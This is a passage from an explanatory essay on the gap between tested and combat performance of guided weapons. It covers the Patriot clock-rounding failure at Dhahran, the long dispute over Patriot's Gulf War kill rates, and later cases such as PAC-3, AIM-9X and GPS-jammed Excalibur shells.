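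GAO traced the failure to the way the computer checked its targets. The radar first searched the whole beam. When it found something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next look and processed only the signals from a small window around that point, known as the range gate. If the object appeared in the window, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and went on tracking it. The prediction was simple:

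next position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The system's clock counted in tenths of a second, always as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Its binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the computer kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest:

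0.00011001100110011001100 in binary = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

The stored number is too small by about 0.0000000954, or roughly one part in a million. In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

At 2,000 metres per second, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time. The same calculation for other running times gives this table:

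| Hours of continuous running | Tenths of a second counted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

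The errors and the shifts in metres match GAO's in every row. GAO's table has one mistake. It lists the computer's time after 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds, but subtracting the error of 0.3433 seconds from 360,000 gives 359,999.6567.

The last column comes from GAO's statement that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. If that shift was 55 metres, the window was about 275 metres wide. A target in the middle reaches the edge when the window has shifted by half its width, which happens after 20 hours. By 100 hours the window had shifted by two and a half times its width.

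GAO's table is based on a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which is 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours is 575 metres, still far outside the window.

### Why the error did not cancel

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this explanation is incomplete, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the system has been running. If the computer converts both pulse times with the same slightly wrong number, the errors almost cancel. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves 2 millimetres.

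After further inquiries, Skeel reported that the cause was an incomplete repair. When programmers modified the 20-year-old software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock's time, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time for one pulse from an accurate time for another, and the full error of 0.34 seconds remained. Skeel does not name his sources, but the explanation fits the numbers, and GAO's account does not explain why the error failed to cancel.

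### What the Army knew beforehand

The first evidence of the fault came from Israel. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours.

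Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. GAO found that they had not used the data to calculate when the system would stop tracking altogether. The calculation was simple, because a shift of 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20 hours.

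On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software correction was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Alpha Battery passed the 20-hour limit more than three days before the Scud arrived. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

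### Why tests had not exposed the fault

After an hour of running, the fault had moved the window by only 7 metres, so a crew that started the system, fired at a target and switched it off would have seen nothing wrong. Patriot's designers had planned for a war in which a battery would move every few hours, and each restart would have reset the clock. But in Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions.

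The fault would have taken longer to show up against slower targets. The same clock error moves the window about a third as far for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour. If the window was equally wide, a battery could have run for about 60 hours before losing its target.

The Army also modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict. If Skeel is right that the adaptation to ballistic missiles introduced the mismatch, no test of the earlier software could have found it. Finding it would have required testing the modified version for as long as crews were running it. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

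## The dispute over how many Scuds Patriot stopped, 1991 to 2000

On 18 January 1991, the day after the air campaign against Iraq began, General Norman Schwarzkopf announced that a Patriot had destroyed the one Scud fired at Dhahran. Hildreth collected this and later official statements, most of which described Patriot as highly successful. Near the end of the war, President George Bush praised Patriot for an almost perfect record in a televised speech to Raytheon's workers. Over the next 14 months, the Army lowered its figures for Patriot's success several times.

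| Date | Saudi Arabia | Israel | Both | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | not given | not given | 96% (45 of 47) | Intercepting a Scud at which a crew had fired |
| May 1991 | 80% | 50% | 69% | Not stated |
| December 1991 | over 80% | over 50% | not given | "Successfully" engaging a Scud within Patriot's coverage |
| February 1992 | over 80% | over 50% | about 70% | Destroying or disabling the warhead, or diverting it from the protected area |
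| April 1992 | over 70% | over 40% | 59% | A warhead kill or a mission kill |

Sullivan and colleagues calculated the combined rates of 69% and 59% by weighting each country's rate by its number of Scuds, about 28 in Saudi Arabia and 16 in Israel. For April 1992, this gives 0.7 × 28 + 0.4 × 16 = 26 successes out of 44. The Army classified 22 of the 26 as warhead kills. It classified the other four as mission kills, two because Patriot had supposedly deflected the warhead and two because the warhead had exploded only weakly.

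The exact total is secret, but Sullivan and colleagues think 44 is right to within two. It includes the Scud that hit the Dhahran barracks, which the Army scored as a failure although no crew fired at it. Analysts still usually call all 44 "engagements".

### Why the first reports were so high

Patriot's display misled its crews. When an interceptor's signals stopped at the moment the computer expected it to explode, the display showed a symbol that operators took as a probable kill, but the symbol did not show that the interceptor was anywhere near a warhead. The Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze could sense a target and explode at up to six times the required distance, and the system would still record a kill.

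Patriot interceptors that missed their targets self-destructed, which looked much like a success to soldiers and television viewers. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told Congress that on their first day in action the batteries in Israel reported hitting warheads that then exploded on the ground.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* summarises the congressional investigation. It estimates that crews or their computers launched at least 45% of the 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. The committee found no fault with the crews and thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know their claims were false.

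### The evidence behind the Army's scores

On 7 April 1992, Richard Davis, GAO's director for Army issues, told a House subcommittee hearing on the Army's figures that the evidence did not support the 70% claim made that February (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). The Army had relied mainly on two documents, and neither was suitable.

One was a spreadsheet that officers at the Army's training command had compiled from telephone calls during the war. In several cases, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The spreadsheet also listed some warheads as destroyed when callers had reported that the Scud was diverted. The officer in charge told GAO that he had meant it to keep colleagues informed and had never tried to check or refine the data. Hildreth found that it listed about 30% more warhead kills than the Army claimed.

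The other was a draft report by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory on craters. It covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia and depended on one engineer, who worked there for five days in February 1991 and 19 in March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, and by then people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. One photograph in the draft, supposedly of a warhead that Patriot had disabled, actually showed a Scud's fuel tank.

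The Army interpreted this thin record in Patriot's favour. If nobody had reported damage on the ground, the scorers took that as proof that the warhead had not exploded, and credited Patriot. Hildreth thought this might be reasonable in a crowded city, but in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead could have landed in open or thinly populated country, where it might have exploded without a witness. He also mentioned eyewitness reports that some Scud warheads held only concrete, which would not have exploded even if Patriot had missed them.

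The House Committee noted that some Scuds nobody had fired at also broke up on the way down and landed as duds or burned only partly. If a crew had fired at one of these, the Army would have counted its condition as evidence of a kill.

Hildreth was also wary of reports written from memory. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and officers later misremembered whether it had been climbing or descending. Investigators could correct them because the ship's radar had recorded the flight. Only a few such recordings existed for Patriot, all made by Israeli units late in the war.

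Hildreth found only one claimed warhead kill with credible data for every step, from the Scud's launch to its fate on the ground. He did not conclude that the other claims were false, and he acknowledged that better data might confirm them. He objected that the Army's categories of warhead kill, mission kill and no kill did not allow for uncertain cases, and suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown".

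By the time of the hearing, the Army had already restarted its assessment. It dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records from the units and sent a team to Israel, where officials had reached much lower figures. Part of the difference came from the scoring rule. Project officials told Davis that the Israelis counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, while the Army considered only damage from the warhead. But the Israelis also found very few warhead kills. Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with one, and perhaps with partial damage to two more. In 1993 Moshe Arens, defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, the wartime chief of staff, said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Israeli government had not published its studies, so outsiders could not check them.

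### Nine per cent of what?

In its new assessment, the Army rated its confidence in each score. It had high confidence that Patriot had killed the warheads of 25% of the Scuds. GAO examined these kills in a report that September and found strong evidence for 9% of the Scuds and weaker evidence for the other 16%.

An online summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) is inconsistent about what the 9% is a share of. In one place it is a share of Patriot launches, which would mean about 14 kills. In another it is a share of the engagements that the Army believed were warhead kills, which would mean about two. Sullivan and colleagues, who cite the report itself, make clear that the 9% and the 16% are shares of all the Scuds that Patriot could have engaged, which gives about four kills with strong evidence and seven with weaker evidence.

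GAO considered evidence strong if a recovered Scud had Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or if radar data showed that a Scud had slowed sharply and shed debris after an interception. Weaker evidence was typically computer data showing that an interceptor had come close, together with no reports of damage. Even the strong evidence is not proof, because fragments can break up a missile without disabling its warhead.

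### Counting misses on news videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had begun questioning the Army's claims before the hearing. He first compared damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96%. He then examined videos that television crews had filmed, often from hotel roofs in Riyadh and Tel Aviv.

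At the hearing, Postol reported about 25 clear misses and one apparent hit over Saudi Arabia (*Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, 1992). He calculated how likely this was if Patriot had stopped 80% of the Scuds there. If three interceptors were fired at each Scud and each succeeded independently, each would need about a 42% chance of success to give an 80% chance that at least one succeeded. The odds against one hit and 25 misses would then be more than 60,000 to 1.

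Assuming independence overstates these odds, because once one interceptor destroys a warhead, the others have nothing left to hit. If exactly one of the three succeeds in each successful engagement, only 27% of interceptors hit, and the odds fall to roughly 340 to 1. That is still strong evidence against an 80% success rate, provided the filmed shots were typical and Postol judged them correctly.

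In 1993, Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis explained how they had judged Patriot's intercept attempts, counting each interceptor fired at a Scud as one attempt. They analysed 33 attempts in 18 engagements, about 38% of all the attempts in the war.

Lewis and Postol looked for misses so large that the cameras' low frame rate could not have created them. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. An interceptor had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it, and Lewis and Postol did not try to measure distances that small.

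For each attempt, they found the first frame that showed the interceptor's fireball. Air stops the hot gas within a few milliseconds, so the fireball's centre is a fixed point even when the camera is moving. They measured how far the Scud moved on the screen from one frame to the next, and used that distance as the unit for measuring how far the Scud was from the fireball.

Suppose the fireball first appears N units behind the Scud. The interceptor exploded at some moment after the previous frame, so the Scud may since have moved by up to one unit. At the moment of the explosion the fireball was therefore at least N − 1 units behind it:

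miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × 70 metres

Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if N was at least about three, a miss of 140 metres or more. N averaged about ten. The camera's angle makes distances look shorter, but if the fireball lies along the Scud's path, it shortens both measurements by the same proportion, so N doesn't change. If the fireball lies well away from the path, the interceptor has missed anyway.

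Sometimes the fireball covered the Scud on the screen. The fireballs looked 50 to 400 metres across, much larger than the real explosions, for reasons nobody has fully explained, so an overlap could be a hit or a miss. In these cases Lewis and Postol checked whether a fast object came out of the fireball, whether its brightness or path had changed, and whether there was a flash when it reached the ground.

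The engagement over Riyadh on 26 January included both kinds of attempt. The first interceptor exploded roughly 630 metres behind the Scud. The second exploded 1.3 seconds later, and its fireball covered the leading object on the screen, which Lewis and Postol identified as the warhead. The object continued downwards apparently unchanged, and 11 seconds later a bright flash lit the ground. A reporter described the place as a wasteland, and nobody reported damage. Lewis and Postol believe that the Army scored this engagement as a success.

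The night before, also over Riyadh, an interceptor does seem to have hit a Scud. The target came out of the fireball much brighter, flared 0.2 seconds after the explosion, then faded from view. But a flash appeared on the ground 4.23 seconds after the explosion, about when the warhead should have landed. Lewis and Postol concluded that the interceptor had probably broken up the missile without destroying its warhead.

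They found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a Scud's warhead in any of the videos. They later assessed 29 engagements using more tapes, though two may be duplicates. They judged 28 to be failures and left one undecided because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

### The first objections

Many specialists did not think that news videos could support such conclusions. In October 1992, GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* reported the views of experts from universities, industry and government. They said that a single camera cannot show depth, so miss distances cannot be worked out from one position. News cameras were also slower than those used in Patriot tests, which took 120 to 250 frames a second. The tapes were of poor quality, and television companies had shared and perhaps spliced them, so one clip might combine two engagements. GAO reported these objections but did not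 analyse the videos itself.

Splicing is a fair worry, and the main safeguard is that Lewis and Postol used unedited tapes where they could. The objections about depth and frame rate are weaker. They show that nobody could use the tapes to prove that an interceptor passed within 10 metres of a warhead, but a miss of several hundred metres is much easier to recognise.

At the April hearing, Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued more specifically that even a perfect interception looks like a late explosion behind the target. An interceptor explodes just in front of the warhead it destroys, and the Scud has flown past that point by the time the camera takes its next frame. Zimmerman was right, but this effect can shift the Scud by only one unit, and Lewis and Postol required three.

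Zimmerman also tried to measure the misses, using the fireball for scale. He assumed it was about nine metres across, which made most of the misses look small enough to be possible kills. Lewis and Postol replied that with such a small fireball, the Scuds on the tapes would typically have moved only two or three metres between frames instead of 70. That would happen only if nearly every camera had been pointing almost straight up a Scud's path. Zimmerman withdrew this analysis at a meeting in May 1993, though he still doubted that the flashes on the ground were exploding warheads.

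Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, argued that something must have been stopping the Scuds because they had caused so little destruction. A Scud warhead held 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish almost any house, and Iraq had fired dozens of Scuds towards inhabited areas with little catastrophic damage. That argument is reasonable for central Tel Aviv, but the House Committee found that many of the warheads the Army claimed as kills had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated places.

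### The Physical Society panel

In the spring of 1993 the American Physical Society appointed the panel that Sullivan chaired. Its members met most of the main participants that May and published their findings in 1999. They used only public information and did not remeasure the videos, so they could judge the method but not confirm each measurement.

The panel dismissed the objections about frame rate and depth as irrelevant to misses of this size. It took two other questions more seriously, the first being whether the bright object on the tapes was really the warhead. From an altitude of about 11 kilometres, a warhead that is not tumbling reaches the ground in roughly 10 seconds, while an empty fuel tank takes 25 to 50. The objects that Lewis and Postol had timed fell at the speed expected of a warhead. O'Dean Judd, one of the panel's six members, supported the overall conclusions but still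 had reservations about the identification.

The panel also asked whether the ground flashes were explosions. Iraq's warheads contained Tritonal, a mixture of TNT and aluminium powder. After it detonates, the leftover aluminium burns in the air for about 0.1 to 1 second, which fits the length of the flashes. The Army recovered only three dud warheads from Scuds that Patriot engaged, and Lewis and Postol had video of one of them. The video showed no flash, though the camera may have lost the object just before it landed. In their main group, a camera followed the object to the ground in nine other engagements, and all nine showed a flash.

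The panel then compared the two sets of scores. The Army claimed 18 failures among all 44 Scuds, while Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 among those on video alone. Both counts could not be right, even if Patriot had succeeded against every Scud that the cameras missed. The panel repeated the comparison using only the engagements with extensive ground damage or a ground flash. That left 19 failures, one more than the Army claimed for the whole war. If two of the 19 were Scuds that the Army believed Patriot had deflected, the contradiction would disappear only if Patriot had also succeeded in all but one of the other 25 engagements.

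### Did the criteria make success impossible?

Robert Stein and John Kantelis of Raytheon answered the panel together with Zimmerman, nearly nine years after the war. Stein and colleagues argued that Lewis and Postol's rules "virtually guarantee" failure. To pass them all, an interceptor would practically have to make a Scud disintegrate, which nobody had claimed Patriot could do. They sorted the 29 engagements by the most convincing reason for scoring each one as a failure:

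| Main reason for the score | Engagements | Response of Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | Accept all as failures |
| Only clear misses on the video | 4 | Dispute two |
| A fast object left the fireball unchanged | 3 | Reject the reason |
| A flash on the ground | 12 | Reject the reason |
| Other | 2 | Reject the reason |

Their objection to the three unchanged objects is persuasive. A few 50-gram pellets could wreck a warhead's fuze, batteries or wiring without visibly changing its path. The disabled warhead would fall like a live one, and Lewis and Postol would count the intercept as a failure.

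One of the two "other" cases also supports the charge. The fireball covered the Scud, which came out looking different, and there was no flash or reported damage. The warhead was then recovered as a dud. Lewis and Postol still scored the case as a failure, because they thought fragments could not have reached the fuze behind the warhead without setting off the warhead's explosive. They also cited an Israeli source who said the fuze was defective, not damaged. They may be right, but the video evidence was about as favorable to Patriot as it could have been.

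Much more depends on the 12 flashes. Stein and colleagues argued that a heavy object falling at high speed can produce a flash without any explosive. They cited tests of an American anti-tank missile with a solid, non-explosive head, whose impacts looked similar. They also said the panel had misunderstood the Army's count of duds. The Army counted a warhead as a dud only if it was intact enough to confirm that it had not exploded, so other warheads might have landed in pieces or made only small craters.

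The impact energies weaken the first of these arguments. The panel estimated that an intact Scud would hit the ground with 2,700 megajoules of energy, more than twice the 1,100 megajoules in its explosive. But a warhead that had separated from the missile would hit with only 74 megajoules, about 7% of the explosive's energy. The panel found no video of an intact Scud reaching the ground. Stein and colleagues maintain that some Scuds did not break up, so impact alone might explain a few of the flashes, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

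Stein and colleagues also claimed direct evidence that two of the engagements Lewis and Postol had scored as clear misses were not misses. In one case, searchers had found Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments, and in the other, debris with parts of a Patriot embedded in it. They attributed the conflict to the angle at which the two missiles could cross, which Lewis and Postol's simpler geometry left out. If the debris came from those engagements, the video method produced at least two serious errors. But outside analysts could not check the claim, because the Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret and two of the three critics of the video method worked for Patriot's manufacturer.

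If the flashes are not evidence of explosions, the panel's contradiction disappears. The two sides then agree on only ten failures, eight identified from ground damage and two from clear misses, which is fewer than the Army's own count of 18.

### Three success rates for the same Scuds

The same 44 Scuds give very different success rates under different definitions:

| Definition of success | Successes out of 44 | Rate |
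|---|---|---|
| Warhead kill or mission kill, by the Army's final score | 26 | 59% |
| Warhead kill, by the Army's final score | 22 | 50% |
| Warhead kill with strong evidence, by GAO's review | 4 | 9% |

The Army's own figure for warhead kills was 52%, which would fit 22 kills out of 42 Scuds.

The Army often counted a Scud as stopped when nobody had found damage. GAO's 9%, by contrast, includes only the kills with good evidence. It leaves out any real kill that nobody could document, so it is not an estimate of Patriot's true success rate.

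The videos do not establish the true rate either. If all 28 of Lewis and Postol's failures are correct, Patriot could still have destroyed the warheads of the other 16 Scuds, or 36%. But every success would then have gone unfilmed, which is very unlikely. Even if Patriot had destroyed only three of the 44 warheads, and the cameras had filmed engagements at random, the chance that all three went unfilmed would be about 4%. The filming was not random, because the crews filmed from a few places and clouds often blocked the view. Still, a rate of a few per cent fits the videos much better than one near 50%.

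The high early claims lacked adequate evidence. The 96% figure allowed for only two failures among the Scuds that crews fired at. Even Stein and colleagues accept eight failures from ground damage alone, and crews had fired at all of those Scuds except the one at Dhahran. Nobody has established the true success rate. The video evidence, the Israeli accounts and GAO's review all suggest it was low, though they conflict on individual engagements, and the Army's evidence for a much higher rate is weak.

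### What the missing instruments would have recorded

To score an interception, an analyst needs to know where the warhead was when the interceptor exploded and what happened to the warhead afterwards. On a test range, high-speed cameras in several positions and other instruments record the flight. In the Gulf War most units had no recorder, so an operator had to press a button during the attack to get a printout of the radar track, which covered only that moment. Hildreth found such printouts for about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills. Only one showed an interceptor exploding at its target, and it could not show whether the warhead had survived.

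A quick and thorough search of the ground could have made up for some of this. Israeli teams searched promptly after each attack, but searches in Saudi Arabia were neither prompt nor systematic. Saudi officials had also said they would limit public discussion and filming of the damage. By the time anyone tried to settle the question, much of the evidence was gone or had never existed.

Combining the videos with the Army's secret records might still have resolved some cases. In March 1994 the Physical Society offered to do this if the government gave it access to the records. The Pentagon declined in May, saying that another independent review would add little to what it knew about Patriot's performance.

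The Army also used test results when it scored Patriot's performance in the war. Hildreth reports that its scorers assumed, partly because of tests from the late 1980s onwards, that Patriot could be expected to engage and destroy Scuds. A combat score that depends on test results cannot show whether those results held in combat, so the size of the gap between Patriot's test and combat performance is as uncertain as its combat success rate.

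Nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices carried out the Army's evaluation with help from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge it after a war. They also proposed sending technical staff with new weapons to collect data in combat, because the crews are too busy. Stein and colleagues said they agreed almost completely with these lessons.

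### Political success

Some of Patriot's defenders judged its success by something other than destroyed warheads. At the April hearing, General Jay Garner described its record as "a miracle performance". The Army called Patriot operationally successful, although it had no scientific proof of this.

Postol agreed that Patriot had succeeded in one sense, because it had a "tremendous positive psychological and political impact for the coalition". He added that before the war he might have considered a 10% interception rate pretty good against such difficult targets. The political effect depended on what people believed while the Scuds were falling. Patriot could have had that effect at almost any kill rate, so the effect is not evidence that the rate was high.

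The belief also influenced decisions after the war. Hildreth writes that Patriot's reputation helped justify spending on improving it, more money for the Strategic Defense Initiative (the American missile-defence research programme), and plans for a limited defence of the United States. The House Committee worried more that commanders who expected Patriot to stop nearly every missile might send troops to places where it would stop almost none.

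## Whether later weapons closed the gap, 1991 to 2026

Investigators rarely spend years on a weapon that works, so the failures of Sparrow over Vietnam and Patriot in 1991 could make the gap between test and combat performance look more general than it is. Among other weapons, some performed about as well as anyone had hoped, and some did so only until the enemy found a way to interfere with them. For several recent claims, outsiders don't have the data to calculate a kill probability.

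### Bombs and cruise missiles in 1991

American crews had good results with air-to-air missiles in the 1991 war. The Pentagon and the manufacturers made even stronger claims for their bombs and cruise missiles. In *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* (1997), GAO compared these claims with the wartime records. Most of the claims came after the war, so GAO's review mainly checks how the military scored combat, not what tests had predicted.

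The Pentagon told Congress that 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and that only 75% of scheduled F-117 attacks led to a bomb release. If 80% of released bombs hit, then 60% of scheduled attacks succeeded (0.80 × 0.75), or 40% without the doubtful hits. GAO's own range was 41% to 60%, which it still considered highly effective.

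Lockheed, which made the F-117, said that 30 F-117s struck 37 important targets on the first night of the war and caused Iraq's air defences to collapse. The records listed hits on 21 of the 37. Intelligence analysts assessed damage to 11 of the air-defence targets and confirmed that the F-117s had completely destroyed two of them.

The Pentagon reported a 98% success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile, but this was the rate of successful launches. GAO called the figure misleading because it implied an accuracy that the missile had not achieved. The public version of GAO's report omits the share of Tomahawks that hit their targets, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the 98% figure overstated the missile's accuracy.

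Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser-guided bomb, which steers towards a spot of laser light on the target, with the phrase "one target, one bomb". In a sample of 20 targets, GAO found that crews had dropped at least two of these bombs on each, four on average and as many as ten. The bomb had therefore not demonstrated its advertised performance in the war, though this does not prove that the first bomb missed, since a crew may drop a second as insurance or before anyone has assessed the damage.

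Pentagon official Frederick Frostic called GAO's analysis simplistic. According to The Spokesman-Review, he argued that commanders had sent the more complex weapons against the toughest defences, which made comparisons with older weapons impossible. His objection is reasonable for comparisons between aircraft, but it does not supply the missing evidence for a third of the F-117's hits. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, similarly complained that GAO's 1996 summary had left the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than cheaper weapons. GAO itself wrote that the performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented".

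The war also did not test the weapons rigorously, according to GAO's summary, because Iraq used few electronic countermeasures, if any. The Navy was adding satellite navigation to the Tomahawk because the missile's older system, which compared the ground below with a stored map, worked badly over flat desert. GAO warned that the new system might be vulnerable to jamming, since tests had not yet shown otherwise.

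### PAC-3 in tests and in Iraq in 2003

After 1991 the Army developed a new Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it instead of by a precisely timed explosion. It hit 10 of 11 targets in developmental tests but fewer than half in operational tests, mainly because of computer faults. An unnamed Pentagon official gave these figures to a journalist for Slate's *Patriot Games* (2003), so readers cannot examine how the testers scored each shot.

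Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ten hits in 11 shots are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 59%. Before the war, the operational tests had found the kind of weakness that the Air Force could have found in the Sparrow if its 1964 evaluation of the F-4C had produced any scored shots.

PAC-3 was in the field when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. Early reports credited it with intercepting four of the six missiles Iraq fired at Kuwait. Slate treated the claim cautiously, because officials in 1991 had mistaken Scuds that broke up on their own for interceptions. Even if all four interceptions were real, four in six is compatible with a true interception rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

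The targets were also easier than those of 1991. Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, reported that Patriot crews had faced no Scuds, only the slower Ababil-100 and al-Samoud-2 missiles. Military.com's summary of her work, *Patriots: "Hold Your Applause"*, adds that two Iraqi cruise missiles flew too low for Patriot's radar to detect. One landed outside a Marine camp in Kuwait and the other near a shopping mall.

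Patriot crews also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing one American and two British airmen. An interception rate leaves out such mistakes because it covers only enemy missiles. The 2003 record is weak evidence that Patriot could stop simple short-range missiles, and no evidence about Scuds. It also shows that a system's interception rate can improve while the system is still dangerous to its own side.

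### Weapons that met expectations

Laser-guided bombs had done well long before 1991. *Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002), a history of guided bombs, describes Vietnam as the war in which they matured. American crews had attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam for years with unguided bombs without bringing it down. In May 1972, F-4s brought it down with laser-guided bombs. A bridge cannot turn or hide, so guidance was much easier than it was for the Sparrow. Scoring was also easy, because photographs showed whether the bridge was still standing.

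In the Falklands War of 1982, British Sea Harrier pilots shot down most of the Argentine aircraft at which they fired the AIM-9L, a Sidewinder that could home on an aircraft from any direction. But the Argentine pilots were flying near the limit of their range and could seldom spare the fuel for a dogfight, so the missile faced few of the hard turns that had defeated earlier Sidewinders. As with the Sparrow in 1991, the test results needed for a comparison with combat are missing.

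The next Sidewinder, the AIM-9X, is a better example of improved prediction, though the evidence comes from tests. *AIM-9X*, by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), describes how the programme used a computer simulation for much of the testing previously done with live firings. IDA, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, helped to choose the method. The engineers planned 25 guided firings by the end of operational testing, compared with 166 for the AMRAAM, the radar-guided missile that replaced the Sparrow.

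Before each firing, testers ran the simulation many times with the same launch conditions and small random variations, which produced a cloud of points where the missile might pass the target. They then fired a real missile at a pilotless F-4 and measured where it passed. The tail probability is the share of simulated results less likely than the real one. In IDA's worked example it is 0.069, so the point where the real missile passed was fairly unusual compared with the simulated results.

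If the simulation is accurate, the tail probabilities from many firings should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard formula, Fisher's combined test, turns k of them into one number:

X = −2 (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₖ)

A very large X means the real missiles have strayed from the predictions too often for chance to explain. Suppose each of 13 firings has a tail probability of 0.2. No single firing would look strange, but together they give X = 41.8, and an accurate simulation would produce a number that large only about 3% of the time. The method can therefore combine single shots from many different situations, whereas older methods needed many repetitions of the same shot.

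By the time IDA reported, the engineers had made 13 guided firings, and 11 of the missiles had hit their targets directly. The tail probabilities were spread roughly evenly, with perhaps a slight excess of low values. IDA points out that the accuracy of the simulation and the performance of the missile are separate findings, because a simulation can predict perfectly that a bad missile will miss.

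Thirteen shots can show that a simulation is badly wrong but may not reveal a modest error. The engineers also checked the simulation against pilotless F-4s, then used it to predict results against enemy aircraft. If an enemy invents a decoy that the simulation doesn't include, its agreement with earlier firings will not show how the missile will respond to that decoy.

### Excalibur and Russian jamming

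Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS, is the clearest recent case of a weapon that worked until the enemy adapted. A Kyiv Post analysis in April 2023 credited it with landing within four metres of its target at ranges of up to 50 kilometres. GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. It can also broadcast false signals that make the shell miscalculate its position and drift off course.

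Ukraine's military studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that its crews had fired from American howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. A crew therefore needed about two shells for each hit in January and about 17 in August.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress a better-known and more dramatic account in March 2024. He said Excalibur had hit 70% of the time at first and only 6% after six weeks. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes his statement, including his claim that a new weapon stays at its best for about two weeks. The Ukrainian study gives a lower starting rate and a decline over seven months. Because its sample is known, it is better evidence of how fast the shell's performance fell.

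Even the Ukrainian figures are uncertain. The Washington Post, which revealed the confidential assessments, noted that the data for the later months were incomplete. If crews in those months were more likely to report failures than hits, 6% is too low. The published accounts also do not define a hit. Ukraine's military assessed its own shells and had a reason to stress the problem, because it wanted American help to fix it.

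Two reports, one of which The New York Times (2024) saw, agreed that the weapons had performed well at first and lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted. Two artillery commanders told the newspaper that the Ukrainian military had stopped using the weapons. Ukrainian officials cited in TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* said the United States had also stopped sending Excalibur shells because so many failed. Because the Ukrainian military stopped using an expensive weapon in the middle of a war, it probably believed its own figures, and the decline was almost certainly large even if 6% is not exact.

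The same jamming did not ruin every weapon. Ukraine also received JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones. The manufacturer issued a software correction, and TurDef reports that Ukraine kept using the bombs. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, records that a Ukrainian Air Force spokesperson had praised the bombs' accuracy, while leaked American documents described concerns about jamming. RUSI found no exact public information on how effective the bombs were, so the correction's success is hard to measure.

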